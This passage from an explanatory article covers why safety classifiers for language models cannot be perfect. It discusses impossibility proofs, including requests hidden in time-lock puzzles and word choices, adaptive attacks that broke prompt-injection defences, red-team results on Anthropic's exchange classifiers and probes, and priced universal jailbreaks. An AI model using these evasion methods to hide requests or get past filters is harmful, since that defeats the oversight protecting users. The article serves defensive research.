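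They conclude that the filter must either allow every output or block every output.

Suppose a filter is meant to block only the sentence "Bake the loaf for an hour." Let g swap that sentence with "Water the ferns on Tuesday" and leave all other text unchanged. The model could have produced the fern sentence by applying g to the baking sentence, and a user who knows g would read it as baking advice. By the second premise, the filter has to block the fern sentence. For any other sentence, there is a g that swaps it with the baking sentence, so the filter has to block everything.

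The second premise is that y(T(x)) = y(x) for every reversible transformation T. A stress test needs this to hold only for the transformations the tester has chosen.

The proof shows that such a swap is possible, not that it is likely. Almost everyone who writes about ferns means ferns, so a filter that lets the sentence through will rarely be wrong. The swap also gives the user no new information, because nobody can write down this g without already knowing the baking sentence. To get unfamiliar information out of a model, a user needs a general rule, such as encryption, that works on text the user has not seen. Encrypted output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block, though it would also block some harmless encoded text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a practical attacker would need such a rule, and that models make mistakes when following complicated instructions, though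 tools for running code reduce that problem.

A second argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners are still worth running even though they face much the same obstacle.

### A prompt that takes too long to unlock

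Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about filters that read prompts. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model, since otherwise the operator could replace the model with the filter. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations. The filter must also let through nearly all innocent prompts, which must be varied.

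The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of steps. The standard example is to compute

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat t times, and extra computers do not speed this up. With t = 10, n = 77 and r = 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut: 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large to guess.

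In their proof, Ball and colleagues hide a puzzle and an encrypted request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model writes by making random choices between likely words. If "warm" and "hot" are equally likely, the choice between them can record a 0 or a 1. Ball and colleagues replace the random choices with the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the prompt looks like any other text from the same source. The target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, uses the solution to decrypt the request and carries it out. The digits look random to a filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

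The theorem proves that such a model could exist. No ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as in 2016, when an attacker stole more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Their assumption about speed is more realistic. Anthropic, for example, has guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

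They also prove versions for stronger filters, which can use any polynomial amount of computing time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). The table compares the results.

| Result | The model | The filter's computing power | What the filter reads | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, outputs | Can apply any reversible transformation | Unlimited | The output | The filter does not know what the user can reverse |
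| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Finds and solves hidden puzzles | Much less than the model's | The prompt | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| The same, with a secret key | Shares a key with the attacker | Any polynomial time | The prompt | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The same, with a public key | Publishes a key that attackers use | Any polynomial time | The prompt | Public-key encryption exists |
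| The same, for outputs | Hides harm in its answers | Any polynomial time, even more than the model's | The prompt and the answer | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is hard to recognise |

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as canonicalization does. It relies on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make, so can a hidden request. A filter that rewrites more heavily might destroy both. Ball and colleagues also note that nobody can yet build a watermark whose strength is fully proven.

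### What the proofs leave open

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every model and every transformation, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary paraphrases or translations. A request in Swahili differs from one hidden in a time-lock puzzle because a classifier trained to handle Swahili can process it with about as much computation as an English request. The theorems would hold whether a guard caught 99.9% of paraphrased harmful requests or 10%. The failures measured on real guards have more to do with training data than with cryptography.

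Glukhov and colleagues say that their first result, the theorem on outputs, does not apply to a filter that sees the whole exchange. If a prompt defines a code, such a filter can use the definition to interpret the answer, though it may still fail to work out a complicated code. A user could also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and request each in a separate conversation, and no filter that judges one conversation at a time can rule this out.

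The last row of the table covers filters that read the whole exchange, but only where harm is difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the answer.

Reading the model's activations removes a different premise. The model in the prompt theorem must decrypt the request before following it, so the decrypted request must exist somewhere in the model's computation. An activation probe might detect it without solving the puzzle. This is a reason to try probes, but it does not prove that they work, because an untrusted model could represent the request in a way that no probe has learned to recognise.

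### Twelve defences and a second look

Attackers do not need cryptography to defeat a defence if they can study it and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

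Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as a retrieved document, to stop the model from following instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while adjusted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to prevent harmful answers, two kinds of adjusted attack succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks never worked.

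The same lesson applies to evaluating text safety classifiers, although none of these three defences is one. A set of paraphrases, translations and encodings chosen in advance is also a fixed test. A failure shows a real weakness, but an attacker who looks for other forms may still get past a classifier that passes. The ensemble success rate from such a test is therefore best read as a lower bound.

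Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographic sense. An operator choosing between imperfect defences also needs to know how much computing power it takes to break each one.

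### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack several versions of a system and recorded the effort involved, which gives some idea of how much work an attack takes. The older version checked prompts and answers separately, so its output classifier could miss an answer written in code words that the prompt had defined, whereas the exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together.

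They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count, an answer had to meet at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives compute relative to the older system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
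|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier, which reads the whole exchange, had roughly half the older system's rate of serious vulnerabilities and refused less real traffic. But its vulnerability rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust and each query were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. An improvement this large over the older system would occur by chance less than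 5% of the time. A real improvement therefore seems likely, although the target models, questions and payments also changed between tests.

Jailbreaks also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks against the older system that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

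Red-teamers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result was therefore evidence only that such jailbreaks were hard to find.

The same caution applies to the final system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. With only one vulnerability found, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the older system's rate. The final system flagged too little production traffic to have achieved its result by blocking everything.

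The probe seems to add information that a second text classifier would not. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, scores from the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those from two text classifiers. An attack that gets past the text classifier may therefore still trigger the probe. Combining the two worked better than either alone, though the researchers chose how to weight them using the same data they used to measure the benefit.

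*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Zhu and colleagues later found that it evaded a deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack's developers used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated flags. They recommend monitoring across many messages as well as judging each exchange, because a long search for a jailbreak leaves a pattern even if the final message looks harmless.

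### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to estimate the cost of breaking deployed models. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. Seventeen of them transform the request, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

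The table gives the results for the four main models in July 2026. Cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
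| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that works is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test more than 300 combinations to find one that works. The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain in which the researchers found no universal jailbreak, so it seems to reflect the size of the search, and it cannot show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

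The dollar figures also depend on the attacker. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate for someone who needs just one jailbreak but wants to confirm that it is reliable. For Grok 4.5, this costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where they found a jailbreak, or between $719 and $954 without a cheap first screening. Changing the assumptions alters the order of the domains by cost, but not the order of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four in the second estimate. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which seems to overstate the result, since the full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

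An automated judge decided which attacks had worked, and it missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample of 600 responses. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% bar. So many jailbreaks reached the bar that the judge must miss a smaller share of successes on the strongest attacks, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably still too low. The counts of zero seem more reliable, because people found no successful jailbreaks among 200 sampled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are earlier models from the two companies whose models had those counts.

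The test measured whole products, including the target models' own refusals, so it does not isolate their classifiers. It also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which were so effective in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The launch announcement therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Developers can change a test result quickly. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which has now been addressed, and lifted the restrictions on June 30. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks after the restrictions were lifted.

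Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models and estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures are 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show a similar unevenness between developers to FAR.AI's prices, though the two measures are not comparable.

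### Why a higher cost can help

A safeguard that determined people can break may still stop those with less skill, time or money. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they tried, but for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

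The cost of finding a jailbreak matters most when the attacker cannot use it for long. If finding it costs F, and the attacker then gets n harmful answers at a cost of c each, the average cost per answer is

F/n + c

If the search costs F = $14,000 and the attacker gets 1,000 answers, the search adds $14 to the cost of each answer. If the developer fixes the problem after ten answers, the search adds $1,400 to each. With F = $58, these amounts are about 6 cents and $5.80. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

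Longer searches are also easier to notice. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker who needed ten attempts would keep the account about 90% of the time, and one who needed 500 would keep it less than 1% of the time. Disguises can also reduce the accuracy of the model's answers, as they did on the graduate-level science questions, though the strongest models now lose little.

Higher costs are much less of an obstacle to a group that can easily afford $14,000, or to anyone who can copy a published jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI report, describes a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that people had shared on social media and that worked unchanged on the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models are open-weight, meaning users can download and run them, so the developer cannot repair copies already in use. An attacker blocked by one company's classifiers can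 also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Strong classifiers therefore reduce the overall danger mainly when the protected model can do harm that less protected models cannot.
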